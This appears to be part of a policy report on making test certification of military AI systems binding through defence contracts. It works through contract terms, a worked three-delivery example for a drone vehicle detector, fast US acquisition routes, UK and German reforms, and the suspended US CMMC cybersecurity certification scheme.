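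| Italy | National Armaments Directorate | Technical directorates and service test centres | Defence AI strategy; AI test rule unconfirmed | General conformity check, if the contract sets AI criteria |
| Canada | Defence Investment Agency for major purchases; other federal buyers | National Defence test establishments | 2024 strategy; AI test rule unconfirmed | The strategy does not by itself |
| Japan | Acquisition, Technology & Logistics Agency | The agency and the Self-Defense Forces; ministry reviewers for AI | June 2025 guideline, for research and development | The guideline has no contract clause |

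## Which contract terms would make certification binding?

A certification requirement binds a supplier when the supplier loses something for lacking a certificate, such as the right to bid, a payment or next year's renewal. The rules in G7 states mostly let the officials who write each contract decide whether to impose such a loss and which one. Goussac and Boulanin consider the contract stage critical because it settles what the supplier must deliver and prove, including its claims about its own tests, and who is accountable when something fails. Officials can attach the loss at any point from the tender to the last year of service, but some points put far more pressure on the supplier than others, and at some the requirement is much easier to waive.

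### Before the ministry signs

A ministry can refuse to consider any bidder without a certificate. Suppliers must then pay for testing before they bid, and officials don't have to weigh certification against other factors. But no standard certificate exists for a vehicle detector, so the army might get no bids, or only one, from a firm that had its product tested for an earlier customer. New firms would have to pay for tests before they had any revenue. Officials can also suspend such a condition. A memorandum of 13 July 2026 suspended the move to the second phase of the US Department of Defense's cybersecurity certification scheme, according to a rule change from the department's head of contracting policy (Tenaglia, 2026).

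A scored criterion is less strict than a mandatory one, because the ministry awards points for a certificate and firms without one can still compete. Suppose price carries 60 points out of 100 and the certificate carries 10, and each bidder's price score is 60 times the lowest price divided by its own price. A firm can then skip the test and still match an equally good certified rival by bidding one-sixth less.

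If certification is a condition of award, the ministry picks its preferred bidder but signs only after a laboratory has certified the product. Only one firm needs a full test, and that firm has a strong reason to cooperate. Testing takes time, though, and rival bids may lapse in the meantime. If the product fails, officials must go back to a runner-up who knows they have few choices left. The condition also covers only the version that the laboratory tested, so it gives no protection against a worse version six months later.

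### Delivery, payment and the years after

The contract can require the supplier to deliver test reports, raw results and logs. The ministry can then refuse to pay for a missing report, and its lawyers can use the material in their legal review. This term is weak on its own, because a supplier can meet it by handing over a complete and honest report of a failed test.

If the acceptance criteria require a valid certificate, the army is entitled to reject a detector that fails its test. Accepting too soon is risky because the standard American inspection clause for fixed-price supplies has long made acceptance final, except for hidden defects, fraud, gross mistakes amounting to fraud and any other exceptions in the contract. An army that accepts the detector in June and discovers in November that it fails at dusk may have no claim unless the criteria mentioned dusk. Some contracts also treat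 silence as acceptance after a set number of days, so a queue at the laboratory could oblige the army to pay for untested software.

A milestone payment ties part of the price to the certificate, but how strongly it binds the supplier depends on the type of contract. Under a fixed-price contract, the supplier bears the cost of a failed test. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the ministry pays the supplier's allowable costs, so it may end up paying for the retraining and the retest. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Backs Contractor Efficiency Gains on Fixed-Price Awards* reports that an executive order has made fixed-price and performance-based contracts the default in American federal procurement. The Department of War confirmed in a memorandum that suppliers on these contracts carry the performance risk and may keep what they save through efficiency. This makes certificate milestones more useful but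 also rewards suppliers for spending less on testing, so the contract has to specify the number of trials.

Many contracts give the ministry an option to extend for another year. The ministry can decline without proving that anyone broke the contract, so renewal is a good time to ask for a current certificate. It can also add new terms to an old contract then, because the supplier wants the extension. In *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, White House budget director Vought (2025) told agencies to add new terms to existing language model contracts, where practicable, before extending them. The ministry has less leverage when the army depends on a system. If every patrol uses a detector, for example, the supplier knows the army will probably renew whatever the certificate shows.

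A warranty obliges the supplier to fix faults for a period after acceptance. With machine learning, the parties have to agree what a fault is. A detector that misses trucks in snow isn't faulty if its certificate excludes snow, so the warranty should promise a measured performance within the certified conditions. This matters more if the ministry buys broad permission to use a product. Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned contract language allowing "any lawful use" of AI systems. Such language would let the army fly the detector at night, but a sensible supplier would still not guarantee that it works then.

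The Department of Energy's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2026), an instruction to that department's contracting officers, contains a clause much like a warranty. When officials give notice of repeated or systemic inaccurate outputs, the contractor must take reasonable corrective measures at no extra cost. But the two sides set the deadline by agreement, so a reluctant contractor could stall. The ministry also has to notice the errors, so someone must keep checking the detector against labelled footage.

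Termination is the most severe sanction and the hardest to use. If an American official ends a contract for default and a court finds the decision unjustified, the usual clauses treat it as termination for the government's convenience, and the government pays the supplier's costs. A certificate with a numerical threshold makes default easier to prove. However, termination still leaves the unit without its detector, so the threat is credible only if the army can run the software without the supplier or buy another detector. The United States can also act against a company rather than a single contract. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* reports that a federal appeals court backed the department's removal of the AI developer Anthropic from its supply chain.

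Acceptance criteria and milestone payments avoid this problem, because officials can enforce them without ending the relationship.

### Audit, incidents, subcontractors and false statements

Audit rights let officials check that a certificate's entries are true. Officials need to see the supplier's test records, the origin of its training data and the list of versions it has released. The contract should extend these rights to any laboratory the ministry appoints and keep them in force after the final payment, because an accident investigation may begin years later.

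The contract should require only as much access to the model as the test needs. A laboratory can count the trucks a detector misses by running it, without seeing its weights, the numbers set by training. A red team may want the weights because they make it easier to design camouflage against the model. The supplier could let the team examine them on a computer at its premises without taking a copy. Vought advises agencies to avoid requiring disclosure of weights where practicable, and to ask for enough documentation to judge how the vendor manages risk.

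Suppliers also need to know which failures they must report and how quickly. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the American civil government, set deadlines in a clause on language models that took effect on 19 October 2026. According to Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026), the contractor must report a material violation of the clause or an incident affecting government data within 72 hours, and give 30 days' notice before a material change such as replacing the model. It must also send daily updates until it resolves an incident, and preserve the evidence for 90 days. An army could copy these deadlines, but it would have to define its own incidents. For the detector, incidents might include an attack on a civilian vehicle that the software had flagged, or the discovery that test footage had leaked into the training data.

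These terms cover the whole system only if they also bind subcontractors. The drone maker may hold the army's contract while separate firms supply the detector, label the training footage and run the servers. The army has no contract with those firms, so it can't demand their records. A flow-down clause requires the drone maker to put the same duties into its subcontracts. The Department of Energy's clause applies to subcontractors at every tier. GSA's covers only those that handle government data while they design, develop, deploy, operate or monitor the AI. The main contractor must check that they can comply, and may rely on their statements and existing audit reports.

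Flow-down works badly when the subcontractor is much larger than the main contractor. A twenty-person firm that builds a report summariser on a commercial language model can't dictate terms to the model's developer. The firm remains responsible under the GSA clause, so it may sign a promise it can't keep. Vought acknowledges that when agencies buy through such intermediaries, the information they get depends on the developer's willingness to cooperate. A better term would require each bidder to name, before award, every component whose maker has refused the flow-down duties. The army could then reject the bid, or accept the component and test the whole product more thoroughly.

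In modernisation contracts, the terms needed for certification are often missing from an earlier contract with another firm. For example, the firm that built a drone may have no duty to share details of its camera with the new software supplier. In that case, the army has to amend the older contract first, and the drone maker can charge for agreeing.

Finally, a supplier should face liability for false statements in its test evidence. In the United States, a company that makes a false claim for payment, knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. The false statement must also be material to the decision to pay. The Department of Energy tries to settle materiality in advance with a clause recording the parties' agreement that compliance is material and a condition of accepting and paying for deliverables. In *Universal Health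 Services v. Escobar* (2016), however, the Supreme Court held that labelling a requirement a condition of payment is relevant but not conclusive. If officials pay in full while knowing of a violation, that is strong evidence that the requirement was not material. An army that routinely paid for detectors it knew had expired certificates would therefore weaken its case against a supplier that forged a certificate.

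The supplier should vouch only for facts it controls: which version it sent, what data it trained on, how many tests it ran and whether it left any out. A promise that a detector will always find nine out of ten trucks is a forecast, and if it was made honestly but proves wrong, it should be handled under the warranty.

### Who keeps the data and the model?

CSIS makes the most detailed proposals for the supporting terms in its brief on British procurement. It calls for standard clauses on training data, model weights, evaluation data, operational data and configuration files. The ministry's rights over each would depend on what the mission needs. For the detector, the army might own the footage from its own drones, hold a permanent licence to the test set, and have only a right to inspect the supplier's general training data.

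For contracts above a certain threshold, CSIS adds continuity terms. The supplier would place its training data, weights and configuration files in escrow with a neutral third party, which would release them if the supplier fails or refuses access. The contract would also name a successor and give the ministry step-in rights to take over the work. It would set out exit arrangements and a minimum notice period before the supplier may withdraw or materially change the service. Under portability terms, the supplier would provide export tools and the documentation needed to run the model elsewhere.

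Bidders would disclose their supply chain at award and again after any material change, listing the underlying models, third-party components, and countries where the computing and hosting take place. This could reveal that a supposedly British detector depends on a server abroad that another government's export controls could shut off. CSIS would also require each stage of a fast contract to produce evidence in proportion to the system's risk, and would set aside money for monitoring and updates from the start.

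Suppliers object that the model is their whole business. A firm whose one good product is a truck-detection model could lose its business if the model's weights leaked to a rival, and it may hope to sell the same model to other customers. The brief accepts part of this argument and recommends reviewing how existing terms treat a contractor's own earlier intellectual property, because small firms may depend on keeping it.

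GSA faced the same complaints and changed its clause in response. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement (2026), which represents suppliers, objected to the terms on intellectual property, disclosure and incident reporting in the first draft, published in March 2026. It warned that burdensome requirements could drive companies out of the government market. Legal 500's *GSA Finalizes New AI Contract Clause* (2026) reports that, after two rounds of revision, contractors keep their existing technology, the underlying models and certain improvements, and the government has broad rights over its own data and over developments made specially for it. The clause also no longer covers products in which the language model is incidental.

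That division would suit the detector. The army can certify the general model without owning it, but it does need to keep the footage, the test results and the exact version that passed. The GSA clause would be a poor template for keeping that version, because contractors must delete government data and custom developments, including specially trained weights, when the contract closes, unless the contracting officer directs otherwise in writing. An army that copied the rule unchanged could find, after an accident, that nobody still had the version that caused it.

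Escrow only partly addresses the worry about leaks, because somebody could still steal the neutral agent's copy. The copy is also useless if it is out of date or won't run, so the contract should require a new deposit with every accepted version, and a laboratory should install one deposit from scratch and repeat a sample of the tests. This is cheap for the detector, which fits on a drone's computer. Escrow makes little sense for a large commercial language model, which needs a data centre and specialist staff to run, and whose developer is unlikely to agree to it. For such a model, notice periods and export tools offer the army more than a deposit.

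### The "unbiased AI" guidance of October 2026

The Department of Defense has recently written one kind of model behaviour into its contract language. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and show "ideological neutrality". Vought's memorandum of 11 December 2025 turned the order into procurement rules and gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their policies. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that Tenaglia sent guidance to the department's acquisition leaders on 20 October 2026 and called compliance mandatory.

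The guidance has three attachments for successive stages of a purchase. The office that needs the model uses a template memorandum to select which documents to demand from suppliers. These may include an acceptable use policy, a description of the model, user guides and a way for users to report bad outputs. For riskier uses, according to MeriTalk, officials may also ask about training, evaluations and safeguards. Standard tender language then specifies what bidders must submit, and contract language for the statement of work makes the principles enforceable after signature.

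If the department sends written notice of an output that seems to break the principles, the contractor has 15 business days to respond, according to MeriTalk. The guidance also covers subcontractors that help provide the model. The department intends the provisions to count as material requirements. Under Vought's memorandum, that status is meant to support termination for default when a vendor refuses to correct a violation.

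A performance certificate could be required through nearly all of the same procedures. The office that needs the system would choose the operating conditions and thresholds, the tender would include a requirement for the certificate, and the statement of work would make it a condition of acceptance. The guidance also shows that the department can put a requirement for AI behaviour into contracts through a policy memorandum and templates, without an act of Congress. Such a requirement may be short-lived, though, because Vought's memorandum lapses in December 2027 unless his office extends it.

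Vought's rules could not supply a standard of proof, because nobody can measure "ideological neutrality" the way a laboratory counts the trucks a detector misses, and much of the evidence comes from the supplier's own documents. The rules also cover language models rather than detectors, and they exempt national security systems while encouraging agencies to apply them where practicable. Their period of 15 business days is reasonable for explaining a biased answer but far too long to leave a failing detector on patrol, so a performance clause would need a right to stop using the software at once. The Department of Energy comes closer to certification. It tells its officials to put minimum accuracy and performance thresholds into solicitations, have systems validated before operational use, and require yearly re-verification, although it leaves the figures to each contract.

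Lyskawa (2026), a reporter for the legal news service Law360, wrote on 13 November that officials could apply the guidance's broad language unevenly and that it could deter smaller and nontraditional contractors. EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, had already joined three other organisations in urging GSA to drop similar principles from its own terms, arguing that they were ill-defined. The department lets its components tailor the language to each purchase, so two offices could well ask the same small firm for different documents. Whether firms have stayed away is unknown, since the guidance was less than a month old when Lyskawa wrote.

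A numerical threshold would remove much of the vagueness, because a firm can check whether its detector finds nine out of ten trucks. But test flights cost more than documents, so certification could deter small firms more than a documentation requirement would, unless the ministry pays for the first test. To keep certification consistent across offices, the department would have to set the form of the certificate centrally and let each office choose only the test conditions and thresholds.

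### A contract with three deliveries

Suppose the army buys the vehicle detector in three deliveries for $5 million (all figures are invented). The May version must find trucks in daylight without snow, the September version must also find them at dusk, and the January version must also find them in snow. The army pays $1.5 million for each delivery and holds back $0.5 million until the last version has worked for a year.

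The terms in the table state each duty in full instead of citing clause numbers, because American officials are replacing parts of the procurement regulation. They are doing this through class deviations, which are department-wide departures from the standard text, such as the Department of War's *Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 9*. Lawyers would have to adapt the wording to each country.

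| Subject | Model term |
|---|---|
| Certificate | With each version, the supplier delivers a certificate from the named laboratory, giving all seven entries. |
| Threshold | In each set of conditions, the detector misses the truck on at most one of 54 flights. The supplier has not seen the footage. |
| Earlier conditions | Each new version also passes the tests for the earlier deliveries. |
| Acceptance | The army accepts only in writing and only with a valid certificate. Use, payment or silence is not acceptance. |
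| Payment | The army pays $0.3 million when it receives a version with its records, and $1.2 million on acceptance. |
| Failure | Within 15 working days the supplier explains the failure. It may submit one corrected version within 60 days and pays for the new test. |
| Second failure | The army may reject the delivery, accept it for narrower conditions at a lower price, or end the contract. |
| Waiver | One named official may let a unit use a failed version, in writing, for stated dates and conditions. The army pays $25,000 a month and keeps back the acceptance payment. |
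| Changes and incidents | The supplier gives 30 days' notice of any change to the model, its data or its hosting, and reports serious failures within 72 hours. |
| Escrow | Within ten days of acceptance, the supplier deposits the accepted version and instructions for running it. |
| Records | The supplier keeps its records, and the army may inspect them, for ten years. |
| Subcontractors | The supplier puts these duties into every subcontract for the model, its data, its testing or its hosting. |
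| Truth | The supplier confirms that its records are true and complete, and accepts that the army relies on them when it pays. |

The test requires 54 flights because the supplier gets two attempts. With 46 flights and one permitted miss, a detector with a detection rate just below 90% has a 4.8% chance of passing by luck, and two attempts would nearly double that. With 54 flights the chance is about 2.4% per attempt, which keeps the total below 5%.

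A good detector could still fail the test. One that finds 99% of trucks has about a 90% chance of passing one set of 54 flights. The September test has two sets, daylight and dusk, so the detector's chance of passing both is about 81% at the first attempt and 96% with the retest. A detector that finds 95% of trucks would pass one set only about a quarter of the time. Bidders will add the risk of failure to their prices. The army could lower that risk by paying for more flights and allowing more misses.

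The May version, 5.0, passes, and the army pays the full $1.5 million. In September the supplier delivers version 6.0 and receives $0.3 million. The laboratory records one miss in daylight, which is within the limit, and four misses at dusk.

The supplier's manager points out that the detector found 50 of 54 trucks at dusk, or 93%, which is above the 90% the army asked for. But that score is weak evidence, because a detector with true recall just under 90% would do at least that well in about 36% of tests. If the contract had only required "90% recall", the army would probably have to pay. Because the contract limits the number of misses, the army can reject the delivery without arguing about statistics, and it withholds the $1.2 million.

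A brigade commander wants dusk patrols for an exercise in October. The waiver lets the named official give the commander version 6.0 without accepting it or paying for it as if it had passed. According to the laboratory's report, all four missed trucks were beside a line of trees. She limits the waiver to open ground and to October and November, and tells analysts to check the whole picture, not just the highlighted areas. The army pays $50,000 for the two months.

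Within 15 working days, the supplier explains that its dusk training footage contained very few trucks near trees. It retrains the model and submits version 6.1 in November. The laboratory flies new routes because the supplier now knows a lot about the old ones. If version 6.1 misses no more than one truck in each set, the army accepts it, pays the $1.2 million and ends the waiver, and the supplier deposits a copy in escrow.

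Suppose version 6.1 passes at dusk but fails a second time overall, missing three trucks in daylight because retraining made it worse than version 5.0 at daylight detection. If the drone's computer can hold both models, the army could keep version 5.0 for daylight and accept version 6.1 for dusk only, at a negotiated price. If it can't, the army may end the contract before work on snow begins. It would have paid $1.85 million and kept a working daylight detector, along with the test records that a new supplier would need to bid for the dusk and snow work.

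## Where does testing fit in the fast contracting routes?

The contract with three deliveries is designed for an ordinary purchase, in which the army specifies a product, inspects it and pays. G7 forces also buy AI through faster routes, some of which leave testing to the officials in charge. A certification rule written only for ordinary contracts would not cover many of those purchases.

American officials choose a pathway, which governs how they run and test the programme, and separately a contract route, which governs the legal terms with the supplier. The vehicle detector could therefore face strict tests under its pathway even if its contract required none. The pathway rules change often. According to AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* (2026), an update to a process guide for acquisition staff, the department last changed the instruction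 governing all the pathways on 8 April 2026.

### Prototype agreements

A prototype agreement, officially called an "other transaction", is an American contract outside most ordinary procurement regulation. The department can use one to try out a new product, adapt a commercial one or develop software in stages. Normally a company new to mainstream defence work must take a significant part, or the firms must pay at least a third of the cost. GAO found that commitments under these agreements, for all kinds of equipment, grew from $1.8 billion in fiscal 2016 to nearly $17 billion in fiscal 2021, after adjusting for inflation.

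Suppose the army wants to try two vehicle detectors before choosing one. It invites proposals and signs a $3 million agreement with each of two firms that sets out what the firm must achieve. The firms adapt their software and show it to the army, and an official decides in writing whether each project succeeded. The army can then give a successful firm a $40 million production order without another competition.

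Testing is optional at each of these steps. The U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects* requires firms to be chosen competitively at the start and a prototype to be "successfully completed" before such an order. As amended to December 2024, it does not define success or require a test.

Department policy fills part of the gap. The Defense Acquisition University's *Contracting Cone*, a guide for the department's buyers, tells them to put the conditions for success in the agreement. According to *DoW Other Transactions*, a guide from the non-profit research organisation MITRE, the official must find that the project did at least one of three things: met its key technical goals, satisfied the agreement's success metrics, or achieved a "particularly favorable or unexpected result" that justifies production. A detector that missed half the trucks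 could therefore still go into production if it proved unexpectedly good at spotting artillery.

Policy also requires officials to say in both the invitation and the agreement that a production order is possible, but the statute allows an order even if officials left this out of the invitation. If officials are planning only an experiment when they write the success metrics, those metrics may be too loose for a purchase of several hundred copies. For production orders above $100 million, a senior official must find that the route is essential to critical national security objectives and notify Congress. That finding is about the importance of the purchase, and the official may make it without evidence of how well the detector works.

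Ten of the 18 weapon programmes that GAO selected planned to switch from this route to standard contracts before production, mainly because officials wanted more insight into costs and less risk of overpaying. A test certificate requirement in standard contracts would cover those ten, but only after the prototype stage.

### Commercial solutions openings

In a commercial solutions opening, the department publishes a broad problem, such as finding vehicles in drone video, and firms propose products to solve it. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority to acquire innovative commercial products and commercial services*, officials choose after a "peer review, technical review, or operational review (as appropriate)". They could satisfy the statute with an operational review that flies every detector over the same trucks, or with a peer review in which three engineers read the proposals. The department's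 Defense Innovation Unit used such openings for Replicator, a programme to field large numbers of drones quickly.

Congress widened this route in December 2025. The openings had covered only "innovative" commercial products and services, and Nextgov/FCW's *NDAA* (2026) reports that the department can now use them for commercial buying in general. Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) adds that the follow-on production contract can go to a single firm, subject to the usual justification. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *A Comprehensive Review Of The Fiscal Year 2026 National Defense Authorization Act's*, the same act raised the limit on non-competitive awards that a contracting officer can make without a senior official's approval from $10 million to $100 million. A contracting officer could therefore order $40 million worth of detectors on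 their own after a paper review.

The act also makes it harder to require a certificate in commercial contracts. Greenberg Traurig explains that the procurement regulation must now list the defence-specific clauses that officials may put in these contracts. Once the list exists, the department generally can't make a main contractor pass any unlisted clause down to a commercial subcontractor. A certification clause would therefore have to be on the list, or a senior official would have to justify it in writing.

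Another section could encourage testing. It requires the department to issue guidance by December 2026 on when officials can judge bidders by demonstrations and tests instead of their past contracts. A firm with a good detector but no defence record would then have a commercial reason to get the detector tested.

### The software, middle tier and urgent pathways

The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.87* (2020) set up the software pathway in its current form, with a planning phase and an execution phase. During planning, officials write a test strategy alongside their plans for contracts, cybersecurity and intellectual property, according to a Department of War (2026) paper on systems engineering. During execution, Department of Defense guidance requires the programme to deliver a useful first version within a year of committing funds and further capabilities at least once a year. Testers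 are supposed to work with the developers throughout and automate what they can.

A one-year deadline would probably include only one winter for testing the detector. If the software isn't ready before the snow melts, the army would have to either wait or field the first version with a certificate that excludes snow.

Each programme also needs a user agreement, which assigns the authority to accept the software and decide that it is ready for operations. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a review of the department's weapon test policies, describes these agreements as a commitment to involve users continuously. The agreements would be a convenient place to name the certificate that the deciding official must see.

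Since March 2025, the department has told software programmes to buy through commercial solutions openings and prototype agreements by default. The Defense Acquisition University's *Software Acquisition* page tells programmes to use prototype agreements or similar transactions unless they cannot meet the legal criteria. The software pathway, which has some of the best-developed test rules, therefore now normally uses contract routes that have almost no test rules.

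The middle tier pathway is for weapons the department wants within about five years. Its rapid prototyping branch aims for a prototype that works in an operational environment and that units can keep using. Its rapid fielding branch starts from proven technology and aims to begin production within six months. A five-year prototyping effort has ample time for a few hundred test flights, but rapid fielding has much less, so the evidence that the detector is "proven" would have to exist before the programme starts.

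Urgent acquisition is for needs that commanders want met in under two years, often because troops are already in danger. Testing is still required, but officials can reduce it to fit the deadline. A detector for a unit about to deploy might get 29 flights over the terrain the unit will patrol, and its certificate would cover only that terrain.

Inside Defense reports that the department's 2020 test instruction covers five of its six pathways, including all three of these. The sixth is for buying services. If the army subscribed to the detector as a service, the instruction's rules on developmental testing might not apply, although later policy on operational testing does cover services.

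The Department of Defense's *DoDM 5000.96* (2024), a manual on operational testing of software, also applies to systems bought through "other non-standard acquisition systems", which probably include prototype agreements. Like the manual on AI, it binds only the department's own testers.

### GAO's review of weapon testing

GAO's review (GAO-26-107009, published 11 December 2025) compared the department's test policies with four practices drawn from leading companies. Under these practices, testers help shape the purchase from the start, test in repeated rounds, and collect users' views throughout. They also have access to the developer's digital twin, a computer model that mirrors the real system, and to the digital thread, the linked data that follows the system from design into service.

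The policies reflected these practices mostly in the software and urgent pathways. They largely did not in the middle tier or the traditional pathway for major weapons, which together account for most spending on weapon acquisition. For example, the policies require test strategies for software programmes to include repeated rounds of testing, but they don't require this for middle tier programmes, so the middle tier has short deadlines but fairly traditional testing.

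GAO also looked at eight programmes and found that officials in nearly half of them had not asked testers for advice when drawing up the acquisition strategy. Air Force testers said that negotiating with the contractor for data and models had sometimes taken an extra year. That delay comes from a missing contract term, so it should not count as testing time.

The review has limits as evidence for certification. GAO judged written policies against commercial practice, with the aim of speeding up development. It did not measure whether systems from one pathway worked better than those from another, and it did not focus on AI. It also finished its analysis before the Secretary called for less test oversight and simpler test requirements in a November 2025 memorandum.

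GAO made 13 recommendations. In three, it asked the department to revise its general policies so that testers advise on acquisition strategies, test in repeated rounds, and write user agreements into their test plans. It made three matching recommendations to each of the Army, Navy and Air Force. In the last, it asked the department's acquisition office to require programmes to obtain and use testers' advice.

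The department agreed with all the recommendations to the Army and Air Force and the one to the acquisition office, seven in total. It partly agreed with five, which were the three on its general policies and the Navy's two on early advice and repeated rounds. The Navy rejected the recommendation on user agreements because it thought its existing policy was enough. The department hesitated over early advice because test policy has no authority over acquisition officials, so the acquisition rules have to change first. A certification rule that existed only in test policy would have the same problem.

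All 13 recommendations were still open in March 2026, according to GAO. The department and the Air Force planned to revise their test policies by the end of 2026, and the Army by the end of 2027. The Navy had the same target for two of its three recommendations and no date for the third, which it had rejected. New acquisition policies for all the pathways were due by January 2028.

### The United Kingdom's segmented model

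British defence projects have traditionally moved through concept, assessment, demonstration, manufacture, service and disposal. The Integrated Procurement Model of 2024, which introduced spiral development, kept this framework and set targets of about three years for digital projects and five for platforms. CSIS notes that software and AI still have no separate pathway, so both inherit assumptions made for hardware.

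On 1 April 2026 the ministry divided its purchases into three segments with different targets for the time to a first contract. UK Defence Journal, citing a minister's written answer, reports targets of two years for major platforms such as frigates (down from six), one year for upgrades to sensors, communications and weapons (down from three), and three months for rapid commercial exploitation. Burges Salmon lists software, AI and off-the-shelf drones in this last segment.

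CSIS compares the three months with a previous average of 6.5 years for contracts worth more than £20 million. The comparison exaggerates the change for AI, because the average includes large, complicated equipment, while a detector may cost only a few million pounds.

The three-month target also covers only the time between identifying a need and signing a contract. Any testing required before signature has to fit within those three months, so officials have a reason to require the certificate at acceptance instead.

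Some testing can be done before the contract is signed. The first two stages of the AI Model Arena competition for drone software were scheduled to take about six weeks, with a third stage still to come. The duties in JSP 936 apply in every segment, however short the deadline. If the army adds the detector to drones it already owns, the purchase may belong in the one-year upgrade segment, which leaves more time to test the software with the old camera.

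### Germany's acceleration law

Germany's law to accelerate Bundeswehr procurement dates from July 2022 and was due to expire at the end of 2026. It changes how officials run tenders and how review bodies handle complaints from losing bidders. It doesn't set test requirements, so the ordinary checks by the technical centres and the troops still apply after the contract is signed. In July 2025 the cabinet approved a broader successor bill, meant to cover all the armed forces' purchases until 2035. It is unconfirmed whether the final version affects testing.

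The 2022 law does affect who could supply a certificate. German buyers normally have to split large contracts into lots so that smaller firms can bid, but the law makes it easier for the armed forces to combine lots, including to save time. The army could then buy the drone and the detector from one main contractor and require a single certificate for the whole system. The detector's developer would become a subcontractor, so its test data would reach the army only through a flow-down clause.

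| Route | Choosing the supplier | Before production or the next release | Before units use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| US prototype agreement | Test optional | Written finding of success required; test optional | No test in the statute; department test policy probably applies |
| US commercial solutions opening | Review required; test optional | No test in the statute | No test in the statute; department test policy probably applies |
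| US software pathway | Depends on the contract route | Required, in repeated rounds | Required |
| US middle tier | Depends on the contract route | Required; repeated rounds optional | Required |
| US urgent acquisition | Depends on the contract route | Required, but officials can reduce it | Required, but officials can reduce it |
| UK three-month lane | Optional | Required by JSP 936 | Required by JSP 936 |
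| German acceleration law | No test in the law | No test in the law | Ordinary equipment checks apply |

### Three ways to close the gap

If Congress or the department put a certification clause only in the ordinary procurement regulation, the clause would not bind a firm with a prototype agreement. It would apply to a commercial purchase only if the clause were on the new list. Prototype agreements and commercial purchases are now the default routes for American software programmes, so the clause would miss much of the AI it was written for. It might apply to a detector once the army switched to an ordinary production contract, but by then a unit could have been flying the prototype for a year.

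One remedy is to attach the requirement to every route. Section 1513 of the fiscal 2026 act does this for AI security by covering any contract "or other agreement". The details could vary by route. The Department of War's *DoWM 5000.103* (2026), a manual on cybersecurity testing, has separate sections for the urgent and middle tier pathways. Suppliers would know about the requirement before signing and could not avoid it by switching routes. But officials would have to amend many documents and update them as the routes change. The rule would also burden small experiments, because a firm with a $200,000 agreement to find out whether an idea works has no finished product to certify.

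A rule attached to the first fielding decision would avoid that problem. No unit could use the detector in operations without a valid certificate, whether the army had bought it, rented it or received it from an ally. The rule wouldn't need rewriting whenever Congress created a new contracting route. But the supplier has usually been paid by then and may have no duty to help with the tests. Officials would also need to define fielding carefully, or a unit could keep a prototype after an exercise and call its continued use a trial.

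The ministry has the most leverage over the supplier when a prototype moves to production, because the supplier's chance at a large order without competition depends on that step. A parallel rule in the U.S. Code, on weapon components and technologies, could serve as a model. It allows a prototype to go into production without competition only after a demonstration "in a relevant environment". Congress could add a similar condition for AI and require a certificate as proof. The army can already make the certificate a success metric in its own agreements. To prevent officials from relying on an "unexpected result" instead, the agreement should say that no production order will follow without the certificate.

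Some of the paperwork for this check already exists. Before a contracting officer awards an ordinary production contract without competition, the Federal Acquisition Regulations System's *Exception for prototype projects for follow-on production contracts* requires documents from the official who ran the prototype agreement. A certificate could be one of them. But this remedy misses products that have no production stage, such as a language model, which a supplier can put on a military network in an afternoon and copy at almost no cost. It also misses finished products the army buys directly through a commercial solutions opening.

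The fielding rule covers the most purchases, so it is the best choice for a general requirement. It would work much better if every agreement, on any route, also required the supplier to provide a test copy and its records. This would add little burden even in a small experiment, and it would prevent the year of negotiation that Air Force testers described. For prototype agreements, the army should also add the production condition, because a firm hoping for a $40 million order has a strong reason to fix a detector that fails at dusk.

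## What have compulsory certificates already done in defence contracts?

Defence ministries already make some contracts depend on a supplier's cybersecurity, and they don't normally let an aircraft fly without airworthiness approval. The American cybersecurity scheme is the best evidence of how a certificate requirement can go wrong. In July 2026 the Department of Defense suspended the scheme's main part, nearly four months before it was due to start.

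### The American cybersecurity certificate

The Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) checks how well a supplier protects government information on its own computers. American defence contracts already required that protection, but suppliers mostly vouched for it themselves. In 2019 the Defense Department's inspector general reported that the contractors it had audited did not consistently apply the required controls. The department launched CMMC the next year so that outsiders would check suppliers before awarding them contracts.

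| Level | What the supplier handles | Security requirements | Check in the original plan | Check since 13 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract information not meant for the public | 15 | Self-assessment every year | Unchanged |
| 2 | Sensitive but unclassified information, such as technical drawings | 110 | Self-assessment or outside assessor, depending on the contract | Self-assessment every three years |
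| 3 | Some of the more sensitive unclassified information | More than 110 | Government assessors | Suspended |

A company must also affirm every year that it still complies, or its Level 2 status lapses. According to the Department of War, a Level 2 firm that falls short on some requirements can hold a conditional status for 180 days while it fixes the shortfalls.

The scheme took more than five years to enter contracts. The first version had five levels and required outside assessments. HSToday's *Department of War Suspends CMMC Phase II, Launches 60-Day Review* reports that a 2021 review cut the levels to three and let many more firms assess themselves, and that the scheme then stayed largely on hold until officials finished the regulations. Self-assessments began to appear in contracts on 10 November 2025. MeriTalk's *DOD Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements* gives the rest of the schedule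 as outside assessments at Level 2 from 10 November 2026, Level 3 in 2027 and the full scheme in 2028.

The July suspension stopped everything after the self-assessments. In a memorandum quoted in SmallGovCon's *Department of War Suspends Introduction of Phase Two of CMMC*, the department blamed "prohibitive compliance costs" and "severe shortages in third-party assessment capacity". On 3 September it told contracting officers to remove outside assessments from current tenders and existing contracts, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Codifies Pause of CMMC Phase 2*. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reported on 27 October that a task force had since outlined short- and medium-term reforms. The pause was still in place when a House subcommittee held a hearing on 18 November 2026.

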